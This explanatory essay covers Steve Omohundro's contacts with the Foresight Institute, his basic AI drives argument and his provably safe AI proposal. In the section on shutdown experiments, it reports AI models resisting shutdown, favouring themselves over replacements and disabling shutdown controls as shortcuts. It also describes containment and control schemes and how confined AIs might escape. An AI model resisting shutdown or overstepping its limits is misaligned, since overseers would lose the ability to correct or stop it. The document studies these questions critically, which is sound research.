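# Steve Omohundro and the Foresight Institute

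## Who Omohundro and Foresight are, and what is recorded of their contact

Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist, trained as a physicist, who argued early on that AI systems with goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. He later proposed using mathematical proof to constrain powerful AI. The Foresight Institute is a California non-profit that started out promoting nanotechnology and now also runs workshops, seminars and grants on artificial intelligence. They had public contact at least three times: Omohundro led a session at a Foresight members' weekend in 2007, sat on a debate panel in 2016 and spoke at an online book club some years later. Neither his own biography nor Foresight's biography of him mentions a post at the institute, so the connection consists of those events and whatever Foresight's authors took from his work.

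### From physics to AI safety

*Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, the front page of Omohundro's website, describes his career. He took degrees in physics and mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, and wrote a book on geometric perturbation theory. His later work was mostly in computing. At the company Thinking Machines he designed StarLisp, a programming language in which one instruction acts on many pieces of data at once. He wrote the 3D graphics for the mathematics program Mathematica, designed another language, Sather, and built learning systems that read lips and searched for images. He was also a computer science professor at the University of Illinois, where he co-founded the Center for Complex Systems Research.

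Omohundro began his safety work under the name Self-Aware Systems. The biography that Foresight Institute (2016) printed for its debate day describes this as a think tank he set up to examine how intelligent machines would affect society and to develop approaches that would be "provably safe and beneficial". His best-known idea from those years is the basic AI drives, his name for subgoals, such as self-protection and gaining resources, that almost any goal would produce. The argument uses a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. When the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by that outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total.

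The word "provably" points to formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a written specification. Such a proof covers only what the specification states. Omohundro's next venture, Possibility Research, took a similar approach. It sought new foundations for AI in "precise mathematical semantics", according to the notes to Foresight Institute's book-club recording *Welcome New Players*. By 2016 he was also describing its aims as better programming, decision making, contracts and governance.

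The mention of contracts fits his interest in blockchains, shared ledgers that no single party controls. *Steve Omohundro*, his contributor page on the science website Edge, lists him on the advisory boards of the Institute for Blockchain Studies and the cryptocurrency Dfinity, among others. Smart contracts, which usually run on blockchains, are programs that automatically carry out the terms of an agreement, for instance by releasing a payment once a condition is met.

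He was then chief scientist of the startup AIBrain and a research scientist at Facebook (now Meta), where he worked on generative models and AI-based simulation. He founded and now runs Beneficial AI Research.

Foresight Institute's page about him, *Steve Omohundro*, has the same text as his own site, including the statements that he "invented self-improving AI" and "discovered the Basic AI Drives". The page is therefore not independent evidence that he was first. The claim about self-improving AI is too strong if it means he originated the idea, because the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about a machine that could design better machines.

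### Why a nanotechnology group took up AI

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded Foresight in 1986, according to the institute's entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Their subject was a general-purpose way of building things atom by atom, which the physicist Richard Feynman had sketched in a 1959 talk. The technology did not exist then, and still does not in the form they had in mind. The institute now calls it atomically precise manufacturing.

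The ability to place atoms anywhere is of little use without knowing which arrangement will do a given job, and there are too many arrangements to try them all. Foresight Institute's *AI for Scientific Progress Workshop* (2016) describes a founding vision in which AI would automate this design work. In return, atomic precision would yield much more powerful computers, which would support artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Progress in either field could then speed up the other. Foresight Institute devoted a conference to this "synergy" in 2010, and suggested that feedback loops within and between the two technologies might set off exponential growth.

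A more practical reason came from a series of short technical workshops that Foresight ran from 2014, where researchers kept getting stuck on problems that software seemed suited to solve. Some wanted a program for designing molecular machines, like those engineers already use for ordinary parts. Others expected medical sensors to produce more data than they could analyze.

All of this treats AI as a tool for nanotechnology. Omohundro was concerned with what AI systems might do on their own, and Foresight's later meetings moved towards that question. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper on timeframes and policy, Duettmann (2017) explains that Foresight called its 2017 meeting because some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner. Participants started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in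 almost every domain, and some objected that superintelligence is different from AGI. The objection seems right, and is a reason to check what "AGI" means in any given Foresight document.

The same paper has a section on unipolar outcomes, in which a single AI system or group that holds AI dominates, and multipolar outcomes, in which many such systems or groups are powerful but none dominates. Foresight returned to the multipolar case often, including in the title of a 2024 workshop.

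The three people who matter most on the Foresight side are Peterson, Allison Duettmann and Mark S. Miller, who together wrote *Gaming the Future*, the book that the book club discussed. Peterson has a chemistry degree from MIT, coined the term "open source software" and is a past president of the institute. Duettmann was a program manager there in 2016 and president and chief executive by 2022. She has a degree from the London School of Economics, for which she worked on a moral framework for AGI. Miller, a senior fellow, is chief scientist of the company Agoric and a pioneer of smart contracts.

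Omohundro had ties to this circle outside Foresight's events. He and Peterson both advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* mentions his role, and the 2016 debate-day biographies mention hers. His posts on blockchain were in Miller's field. They may well have talked often, but the public evidence is limited to a handful of events.

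### The documented appearances

Omohundro's earliest appearance at a Foresight event is the best documented. He spoke at Vision Weekend, Foresight's recurring conference for members and invited speakers, which took place on 3 and 4 November 2007 at Yahoo's headquarters in Sunnyvale. *Foresight Unconference on Nanotechnology, Advanced Software, Future Technologies* (Foresight Nanotech Institute, as it was then called, 2007) described it beforehand as an "unconference", where participants make up the program on the spot. The schedule, *2007 Vision Weekend main page* (Foresight Institute, 2007), lists Omohundro for the hour from one o'clock on the second day, alongside seven other sessions on subjects such as new polymers, patents and the end of advertising. Later that month he posted an edited transcript of his talk with his slides, *Foresight Vision Talk* (Omohundro, 2007).

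The book-club session is harder to date, but 2021 or 2022 is most likely. The club met online every Sunday, and Omohundro spoke at the meeting on chapter 9, about artificial intelligences as new players in civilization. He was joined by Trent McConaghy, who works on Ocean Protocol, a network for sharing AI data. The notes to the recording list Omohundro as being at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Foresight was already handing out the finished book by late 2022, according to a workshop report written then.

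| Date | Format | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2007 | One-hour session at Vision Weekend, Sunnyvale | Self-improving AI; designing the year 2030 | Edited transcript and slides, posted by Omohundro; a video link to Google Video, a service that has since closed |
| 19 November 2016 | Panel at the Great Debates of Our Time, San Francisco | Whether to "drop everything" and work on AI | Video of the panel; two short remarks in a transcribed recap |
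| Undated, probably 2021 or 2022 | Online book club, with Trent McConaghy | Chapter 9 of *Gaming the Future*, on AI | Video recording and podcast episode |

In December 2025 Foresight's page on Omohundro listed one related recording, the book club, but this is not a full list of his appearances. The page omits the recap of the 2016 event, which contains his remarks. Foresight released that recap on 14 December 2016, so it is almost certainly the same film as Foresight Institute's *Debates about the future* (2016), a recording with the same date. The entry for that recording credits only the institute as speaker, which would explain why it is missing from his page. Other old recordings could be missing for the same reason.

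### The Great Debates of 2016

The Great Debates took place on a Saturday afternoon, eleven days after the US presidential election, in an old mansion near Alamo Square that had become a startup incubator. Foresight announced four debates with audience voting, followed by a dinner for speakers and members. Julia Bossmann, then its president, wanted a public event alongside the closed technical workshops. She said engineers should not be the only ones to answer the big questions that AI and nanotechnology raise. Duettmann objected to the usual futurist evening, at which one keynote speaker tells the audience what is coming, and wanted several people on stage who disagreed with each other.

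The opening panel was called a debate, but the moderator described it as a casual conversation and "not a formal debate," according to the transcript that Foresight Institute (2017) published. Both the organizers and the audience supplied questions, and he encouraged people to shout out comments.

Omohundro was on the second panel, whose question was "Drop Everything and Work on Artificial Intelligence?" (Omohundro, 2018, *Foresight Institute Great Debate on Drop Everything and Work on Artificial Intelligence*). David Yanofsky, a reporter at the news site Quartz, moderated. The topics included narrow AI versus AGI, safety, deep learning, existential risk and predictions about the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human control or understanding.

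The other three speakers were all building AI or hardware for it. Peter Voss had been trying to develop AGI commercially since 2001. Michael Andregg had co-founded the hardware company Fathom Computing. Monica Anderson, who had led a session on "artificial intuition" at the 2007 Vision Weekend, worked on neural networks and distrusted explicit models. Her event biography gives her favorite line as "All intelligences are fallible", which is in tension with Omohundro's hope for provably safe systems. The video should show whether the two of them argued about this on stage. It is very probably the second on Foresight's list, a 48-minute recording headed "Safety first? Approaches, Predictions", since the other three headings appear to be about long-term thinking, longevity and blockchain.

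Two of Omohundro's remarks are in print, both from the recap film, which is just over three minutes long. In one, he says that nobody should want "some scientists sitting in a basement in Palo Alto" to decide humanity's future, and that the entire world should think about what the ideal future would be. In the other, he warns that AI is moving very fast and is about to transform every part of society, and that "society is not ready".

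The two remarks are weak evidence. Foresight Institute used the film to explain why it held public debates, and they suit that purpose so well that an editor may have picked them for it. It is also unclear whether Omohundro made them on the panel or to a camera between sessions. The basement remark still addresses a question that his technical work cannot settle, which is who should choose the requirements if powerful AI is to meet ones that humans specify. His answer in 2016 was that everyone should take part, though the recap doesn't explain how that would work.

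### The workshop lists

Omohundro is not on any of the participant lists for Foresight's main AI workshops between 2016 and 2024, although the workshops were smaller, more technical and closer to his subject than a public debate.

The series of meetings starts seven weeks before the Great Debates, with a workshop on AI for scientific progress in Palo Alto, which Voss attended. The AGI policy meeting of August 2017 had 22 listed participants, including Peterson, Miller and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. The participant lists for the next two years are more than twice as long. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva et al., 2018), a white paper on coordination between great powers, also lists people who joined remotely. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Karp et al., 2019), on the June 2019 meeting about cooperation, names participants but attributes no views from the discussions,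 which took place under the Chatham House Rule.

After that Foresight turned to cryptography and security. *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, by Duettmann and King, lists the guests at the October 2022 workshop. They included Gernot Heiser of seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel (one with a machine-checked proof of correctness), but not Omohundro. He is also absent from the July 2023 guest list and from Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), the report of a two-day workshop that May on cryptography, security and multipolar scenarios.

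Omohundro's absence from the 2018 meeting's participant list may mean little. The meeting was mainly for representatives of AI safety organizations and universities, so a researcher with his own think tank may not have been an obvious guest, or he may have been invited but busy. The list also cannot show who read his papers or talked to him the week before.

No Vision Weekend talk, seminar or podcast by him from after the book club has turned up in the public record so far, either. The recordings on the institute's current program page, *Secure AI*, feature other people, including Andrew Trask and Nora Ammann. Given how Foresight's catalog treats the 2016 recap, a missing entry is weak evidence that he was absent.

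## The 2007 Vision Weekend talk on self-improving AI

Omohundro had an hour at Vision Weekend on 4 November 2007. He planned to spend about twenty minutes explaining what self-improving AI would probably do, then have the audience design the year 2030 on the assumption that self-improving AI and productive nanotechnology both exist by then. The explanation ran long, and when he reached the design problem he spoke of using "the last half hour" for it. After reading out his questions, he joked that the audience should be able to answer them in twenty minutes. The transcript he posted ends there, so it doesn't include the audience's answers.

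Omohundro defined a self-improving system as one that has models of its own program, its hardware and the logic it reasons with, and uses them to plan and make changes to itself. Nobody had built one, but he counted at least five companies and research groups working toward it, and his own company, Self-Aware Systems, was among those trying. Productive nanotechnology meant atomic-scale devices that can build other atomic-scale devices, including copies of themselves.

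### Why he treated the two technologies together

Like Foresight's founders, Omohundro thought that AI and nanotechnology would advance each other, and he expected whichever came first to bring the other within a few years. If nanotechnology came first, its computers would be fast and cheap enough for researchers to build AI by brute force, for example by simulating a human brain.

He took his figures for this route from *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book on molecular machines. Its computer design uses sliding mechanical rods, a conservative choice that makes the computer's behavior easier to calculate. One processor performs a billion arithmetic operations per second (a gigaflop), fits in a cube 400 nanometers on a side and uses about 60 nanowatts. Power is the main limit, so Omohundro set a budget of one kilowatt and chose 10^10 processors. Together they would draw 600 watts, within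 that budget, fill about two thirds of a cubic millimeter and perform 10^19 operations per second. Allowing some extra room for cooling, he arrived at a computer the size of a sugar cube that he said would outperform all the computers then in the world combined.

Drexler's book also describes the factory, which would sit on a tabletop, weigh about a kilogram, and run on acetone, air and 1.3 kilowatts of power. It would make a kilogram of product an hour at about a dollar per kilogram, and could copy itself in an hour or make the sugar-cube computer in a couple of minutes.

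Eleven days earlier, Omohundro had given the same figures at Stanford, with Drexler in the room. According to the transcript, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Drexler interrupted to say that Omohundro was "crediting the device with too much ability". Drexler said it could make a broad class of working systems, but there were "a whole lot of limits on what can be built". At Foresight, Omohundro still described the output as anything "you can describe and build in this way", a phrase with an easily missed qualification.

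Even with such a computer, researchers would lack the detailed brain scan that a simulation needs. AI has since advanced considerably on ordinary chips. Omohundro had allowed that better ideas might produce AI before brute force did.

### From goals to drives

His argument has five steps:

1. A system with goals chooses the actions that serve them best. Improving itself makes all its later actions more effective, so any sufficiently advanced system with goals will want to do it.
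2. A system that can inspect and change itself will look for its own "vulnerabilities", meaning ways in which it loses resources without any benefit by its own standards, and remove them.
3. A system without vulnerabilities must act as if it were maximizing expected utility.
4. Such a system will protect its utility function from change.
5. It will also protect itself and gather resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach that way.

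In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) argues that denying a system access to its own code would not block the first step, because an intelligent system would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. Giving it an aversion to changing its code would also fail, since it could build a second agent to run the improved version. He thought it better to accept self-improvement and work on the system's goals.

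For the second step, Omohundro described a system with circular preferences. It prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Starting in Palo Alto, it drives to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto. Each leg takes it to a city it prefers, but it ends up where it began with less gasoline and less time, ready to make the trip again. No utility function fits these preferences. A utility function u gives each city a number, so it would need u(San Francisco) > u(Palo Alto), u(Berkeley) > u(San Francisco) and u(Palo Alto) > u(Berkeley), which would make u(Palo Alto) greater than itself.

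Animals can get stuck in such loops. At the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI held two months before, he had described a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month (Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). Evolution removes only the weaknesses that harm animals in the situations they meet. He argued that a self-improving system would also consider situations that had never come up, and so would come closer than people do to the perfectly rational agent of economics.

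The fourth step follows because such an agent rates every action by its current utility function. An action that replaces the function will usually score badly because the future agent would pursue something else. Omohundro compared this to a person deciding whether to try crack, who does not want to become an addict even though the addict might be in bliss. He allowed for a few exceptions, and the 2008 talk gives three: a function that refers to its own stored value, one that takes up so much memory that deleting parts of it is worthwhile, and a commitment to retaliate, adopted to deter an opponent.

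His example for the last step was a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it will win. If somebody turns it off, it wins no more games, so that future has very low utility and the machine "will do everything in its power to prevent that", even though its designer never mentioned survival. The example works because winning chess games is the machine's only goal, and because Omohundro assumes that it understands what the switch does and can act to stop anyone from using it.

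Omohundro told the Foresight audience that there were four basic AI drives. The transcript describes three: using resources efficiently, avoiding their loss (which includes self-preservation) and acquiring more. The fourth, creativity, is the search for new ways to increase utility, and it appears in the Singularity Summit talk and the paper behind it, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). The abstract of the better-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), leaves out creativity and adds drives towards self-modeling, self-improvement, clear goals and the protection of the utility function.

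The omission changes the tone of the Foresight talk. In San Francisco, Omohundro had said that the first three drives might produce something like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath", but that creativity pushed in a more human direction, towards music, love and poetry. At Foresight he listed art, music and love among the things people might lose to more efficient agents.

Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless something in its goals counteracts it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an example of such a counteracting goal, an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. The argument does not settle how often, in practice, builders will produce systems whose goals counteract the drives.

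### The constitution

Omohundro called the utility function "really the only lever that we have" over a self-improving system's long-term behavior, because the system can rewrite everything else about itself. He wanted designers to write an explicit utility function from the start, since otherwise the system would eventually choose its own. The function could include altruism if someone could define altruistic behavior exactly.

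He then described how punishment could also keep AIs in check. Even an agent with no conscience behaves well if society reliably punishes bad behavior by more than the agent hopes to gain from it. Ordinary humans would be too weak to punish powerful AIs, so other AIs would have to do it. The result would be a society of humans, AIs and mixtures of the two, under a constitution that everyone has an interest in obeying. He compared the task to the one the American founders faced when they divided power among branches of government so that no one person could gain too much.

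He suggested some of the provisions himself. He proposed special rights for humans, because unenhanced people would otherwise lose out economically. He also proposed a limit on offspring, since anyone able to make a million copies of themselves could use up everyone's resources, and a cap on the size of any entity, to keep one from taking over everything.

The cap comes last on the list but is important, because punishment deters an agent only while others are strong enough to carry it out, and Omohundro thought almost every agent would want more resources. He did not explain who would enforce the cap against the AIs doing the policing. At the Singularity Summit he had suggested that a weak system could defend itself through "energy encryption", scrambling its stored energy so that only it could recover it. A stronger system would then gain more by trading than by conquest. Foresight's authors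 later favored a similar idea of many powers that check each other, while Omohundro turned to mathematical proof.

Omohundro left most of the constitution for the audience to write. He asked whether someone who is half machine would keep any special rights given to humans, whether AIs have rights and who protects those rights, and whether people should be free to edit out their own conscience. He also asked who would protect the hare from the cougar if the aim is to end all violence, where to set the size cap, and whether a cap would be good today. A nature reserve might hide a weapons laboratory, and the accountability that safety requires might leave little privacy. Omohundro leaned towards allowing every thought and restricting only actions.

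### Does a rational agent have to maximize utility?

The third step of the argument moves from a system with some goals to one with a utility function. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had derived expected-utility maximization from a set of axioms. Omohundro saw that he could not assume a complicated AI would obey these axioms, so he tried to show that breaking them would leave the AI worse off.

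In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that this attempt fails and that later writers on AI safety repeated the mistake. They need a theorem showing that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Thornley finds that none of the theorems usually cited shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent fits the expected-utility model if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but their theorem doesn't mention losses. One of the axioms is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

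The driving example only counts against circular preferences, so it doesn't support completeness. Thornley says that Omohundro's 2007 paper ignores completeness, but Omohundro did address it in the Foresight talk. He said that the theorem requires all outcomes to be comparable, and that this is reasonable because a system may face any two of them and "has to make a choice."

Thornley rejects that defense. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But the dollar may well not change anything, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. They can still pick one if they must.

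Such a person could lose a dollar by trading the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone. But their preferences don't require them to make both trades, and they can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one they already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, they would keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule blocks every trap of this kind without ever requiring the agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent can foresee the trades on offer and its strict preferences are transitive.

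One commenter on the post replied that completeness seems reasonable, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful and economically useful system without it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) give a fuller reply that reverses Wentworth's earlier view. They imagine two people sharing a pizza, each with a veto over any change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first ranks anchovy below mushroom and the second ranks it above pepperoni. The first therefore vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, the second vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni, and they can stay stuck with mushroom. They would do better to agree in advance that each will give up a veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. An agent with gaps in its preferences would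 have the same reason to fill them, and would end up with a utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. The pair in their example ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. The loss also depends on their rule of refusing any swap they do not strictly prefer. Thornley's looser rule would let an agent accept anchovy for mushroom and then pepperoni for anchovy while its preferences remain incomplete. The contract may still help when nobody knows which swaps will come up, so the reply makes it plausible that some agents would complete their preferences but does not show that all must.

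Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended the more modest claim that these arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directed behavior. Omohundro's third step seems to support no more than that. The chess machine example doesn't require more, because a system can resist shutdown to pursue one strong goal without having a complete utility function.

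The argument holds only if the goal outweighs everything else the system cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that survival can serve one of them while damaging another. Without assumptions about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them, we can't infer from the usefulness of survival that the agent will try to survive. Omohundro would probably have agreed, given his emphasis on choosing the utility function, but unlike Thorstad, he expected dangerous behavior by default.

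### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers can now test real AI systems in the chess machine's situation. In a study that Thorstad calls the most comprehensive so far, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of math problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

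Those numbers are weak evidence about self-preservation, because the models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that shutdown was more than an interruption. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when the model was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other".

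Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that unclear instructions caused the remaining resistance. According to Thorstad, it disappeared in three leading models once the prompt included instructions to comply by continuing to call the command. It also disappeared when the prompt included the reason for the shutdown, which was to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. This is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, which should grow stronger when the threat is permanent. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which resistance harmed nobody, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of the problem.

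*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates with a different method. The researchers gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios about whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged each scenario twice with the same performance figures, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. Most models favored themselves both times in more than 40% of scenarios, although Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%.

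A model can produce this pattern by arguing for whichever side it has been assigned, so the test may partly measure role-playing. The effect of extra reasoning also fits poorly with Omohundro's expectation that systems would become more self-protective as they became more rational. One version of Qwen3-30B favored itself in 76.6% of scenarios, while a version trained to reason at length did so in 33.2%.

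Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to remove the unclear instructions and the role-playing. They gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to save a training run that was about to be terminated to cut costs. It could request an extension or disable the shutdown controls. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

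The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits a mild version of Omohundro's argument, in which a system breaks a rule because the rule prevents it from completing its task. But the 5.1% is not a rate of shutdown resistance, because several of the tasks had nothing to do with shutdown and the rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions.

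## The proposal for provably safe AI

In 2007 Omohundro hoped to restrain self-improving AI with a well-chosen utility function and a society able to punish bad behavior. By 2011 he also wanted mathematical limits and had a plan for introducing them. He was then president of Omai Systems, a startup that developed AI technology for other companies to license. In *Rationally-Shaped Minds*, a talk at Monash University in Australia, he described the "conundrum" that making powerful AI safe would probably require the help of AI.

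Omohundro proposed working in stages. The first systems would solve problems only within limits that their builders had established by formal verification. They would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions and improve themselves only in specified ways. People would then use them to design more secure computers, a global "immune system" against accidents and hostile programs, and utility functions for more powerful successors.

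An interviewer asked Omohundro that year about sandboxing, which means running a dangerous program inside a sealed simulation. He brought up role-playing experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and several times talked people into letting him out, although it cost them real money. Omohundro was trying to prove limits on the system instead.

He returned to the subject on 7 May 2023, at an MIT conference on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. In *Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro (2023) called existing alignment methods important but too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees, and sketched a network of proven contracts that would provide them. He was optimistic partly because a system from Meta had proved 82.6% of a set of test theorems from Metamath, a database of machine-checkable mathematics.

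Four months later, Omohundro and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark published the full proposal, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). It argued for letting powerful AI act only through systems proved to meet human-specified requirements. In May 2024, the two men and 15 others published a broader framework, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. It counts provably safe AI as one of a larger family of approaches.

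### How a proof could control an AI

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. The program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to produce such programs in four steps:

1. People write the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out.
2. An AI that nobody has to trust writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification.
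3. A small checker, which people wrote and do trust, goes through the proof and accepts or rejects it.
4. Secure hardware runs the program only if the checker has accepted the proof.

A provable contract is a rule built into software or hardware that permits an action only when a proof shows that stated conditions hold. Contracts could govern drones, factories or AI chips, and "metacontracts" would set the rules for changing them.

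The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The checker tests each line, so its work grows in proportion to the proof's length. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, and there are 2^200 strings of 200 bits, or about 10^60. If an AI can split the problem into two parts with 100-bit proofs, it has to search only 2 × 2^100 strings, or about 10^30. That is still too many to search blindly, but the reduction shows why good subgoals matter so much. *Provably safe systems* cites a Metamath checker of only 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to read in full.

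A smarter AI can find proofs that a weaker one would miss, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. It also can't charm, bribe or blackmail the proof checker, as it might a human supervisor. It could still attack the checker's code or the machine that runs it, so Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the checker and want the hardware to be tamper-proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms, and computers have a finite number of states. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find. This is right for a fully described digital machine, since one could in principle check every state. But the shortest proof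 may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the machine is unsafe. They also assume that society needs certainty. They compare their scheme to drug approval, but regulators approve drugs on evidence from trials, without proof that the drugs are safe.

### A contract for a DNA synthesizer

In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make its DNA. Provable contracts would block the plot at several points, including the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones meant to spread the virus. Tegmark and Omohundro don't write out the synthesizer's contract, but their definitions show how it would work.

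Suppose people decide that the DNA synthesizer must never make anything on an agreed list of pathogens. Experts turn this rule into a formal specification, which has to state how closely a sequence must match a listed pathogen to be prohibited and what happens if a customer orders a pathogen in pieces. The customer's AI submits a DNA sequence with a proof that it meets the specification. Secure hardware in the synthesizer checks the proof, and the machine starts only if the proof is valid. If sensors detect tampering, the hardware erases its cryptographic keys and perhaps destroys dangerous materials. A metacontract sets out how to amend the list, for instance by a vote.

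Another of their contracts has a simpler specification. An AI chip would run only while it received a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire. The issuer could shut down every AI that depends on the tokens by stopping the supply. This would overcome the chess machine's resistance to shutdown without changing its goals, as long as the chip stayed secure and the machine had no other chips to move to.

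### What should the specification say?

Nobody knows how to write "don't harm humans" in a formal language. *Provably safe systems* argues that easier specifications would still do a lot of good, such as a requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

That is a good answer for computer security, but it is much less useful for DNA. A list of known pathogens is fairly easy to specify but doesn't protect against a new virus. The 2023 paper goes further and calls for designs that are provably safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

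Dickson (2024) made a similar criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and the fullest public debate followed on the forum LessWrong in August 2024. One commenter thought the post unfair because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested only synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But Dickson's reading fits the earlier paper, and the narrower version offers much less of the protection that made the example attractive.

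Another commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepted that a program could carry a proof of its own behavior, for example that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but thought it harder to prove that the program will harm nothing else. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, and the specification would have to rule out every such case in advance.

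In reply to a related question, Omohundro narrowed his aim and said he was "focused on making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks", which meant software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. The questioner answered that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge". The end states he had in mind required all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before then was the riskiest. This is a large concession, because the proposal then needs nearly universal adoption, which a proof can't bring about.

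He had a similar exchange that month under *Provably Safe AI*, a list of possible projects he had written with Ben Goldhaber. A commenter who had worked in cryptography pointed out that the field had taken decades to define much simpler ideas of security. When Omohundro suggested starting with provably correct voting systems and prediction markets, the commenter said this was more feasible but wouldn't stop AI-designed bioweapons, and so was no alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro described these projects as a first stage. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but expected any pause to be short and wanted people to use the time to build provable systems.

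### Proofs about the physical world

The second group of objections is about the gap between a mathematical model and the thing it represents. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) promised proofs that the harm would be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Such a proof can be valid and still fail in practice if the model leaves something out. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had raised an extreme version of this worry, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

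Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs in its onboard software would not cause a failure. The proof didn't cover the landing or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

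Biology is harder. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. One would also have to measure the body's starting state and confirm that the actual synthesizer is the one the proof describes. Dickson expects that checking the synthesizer would take continuous physical inspections.

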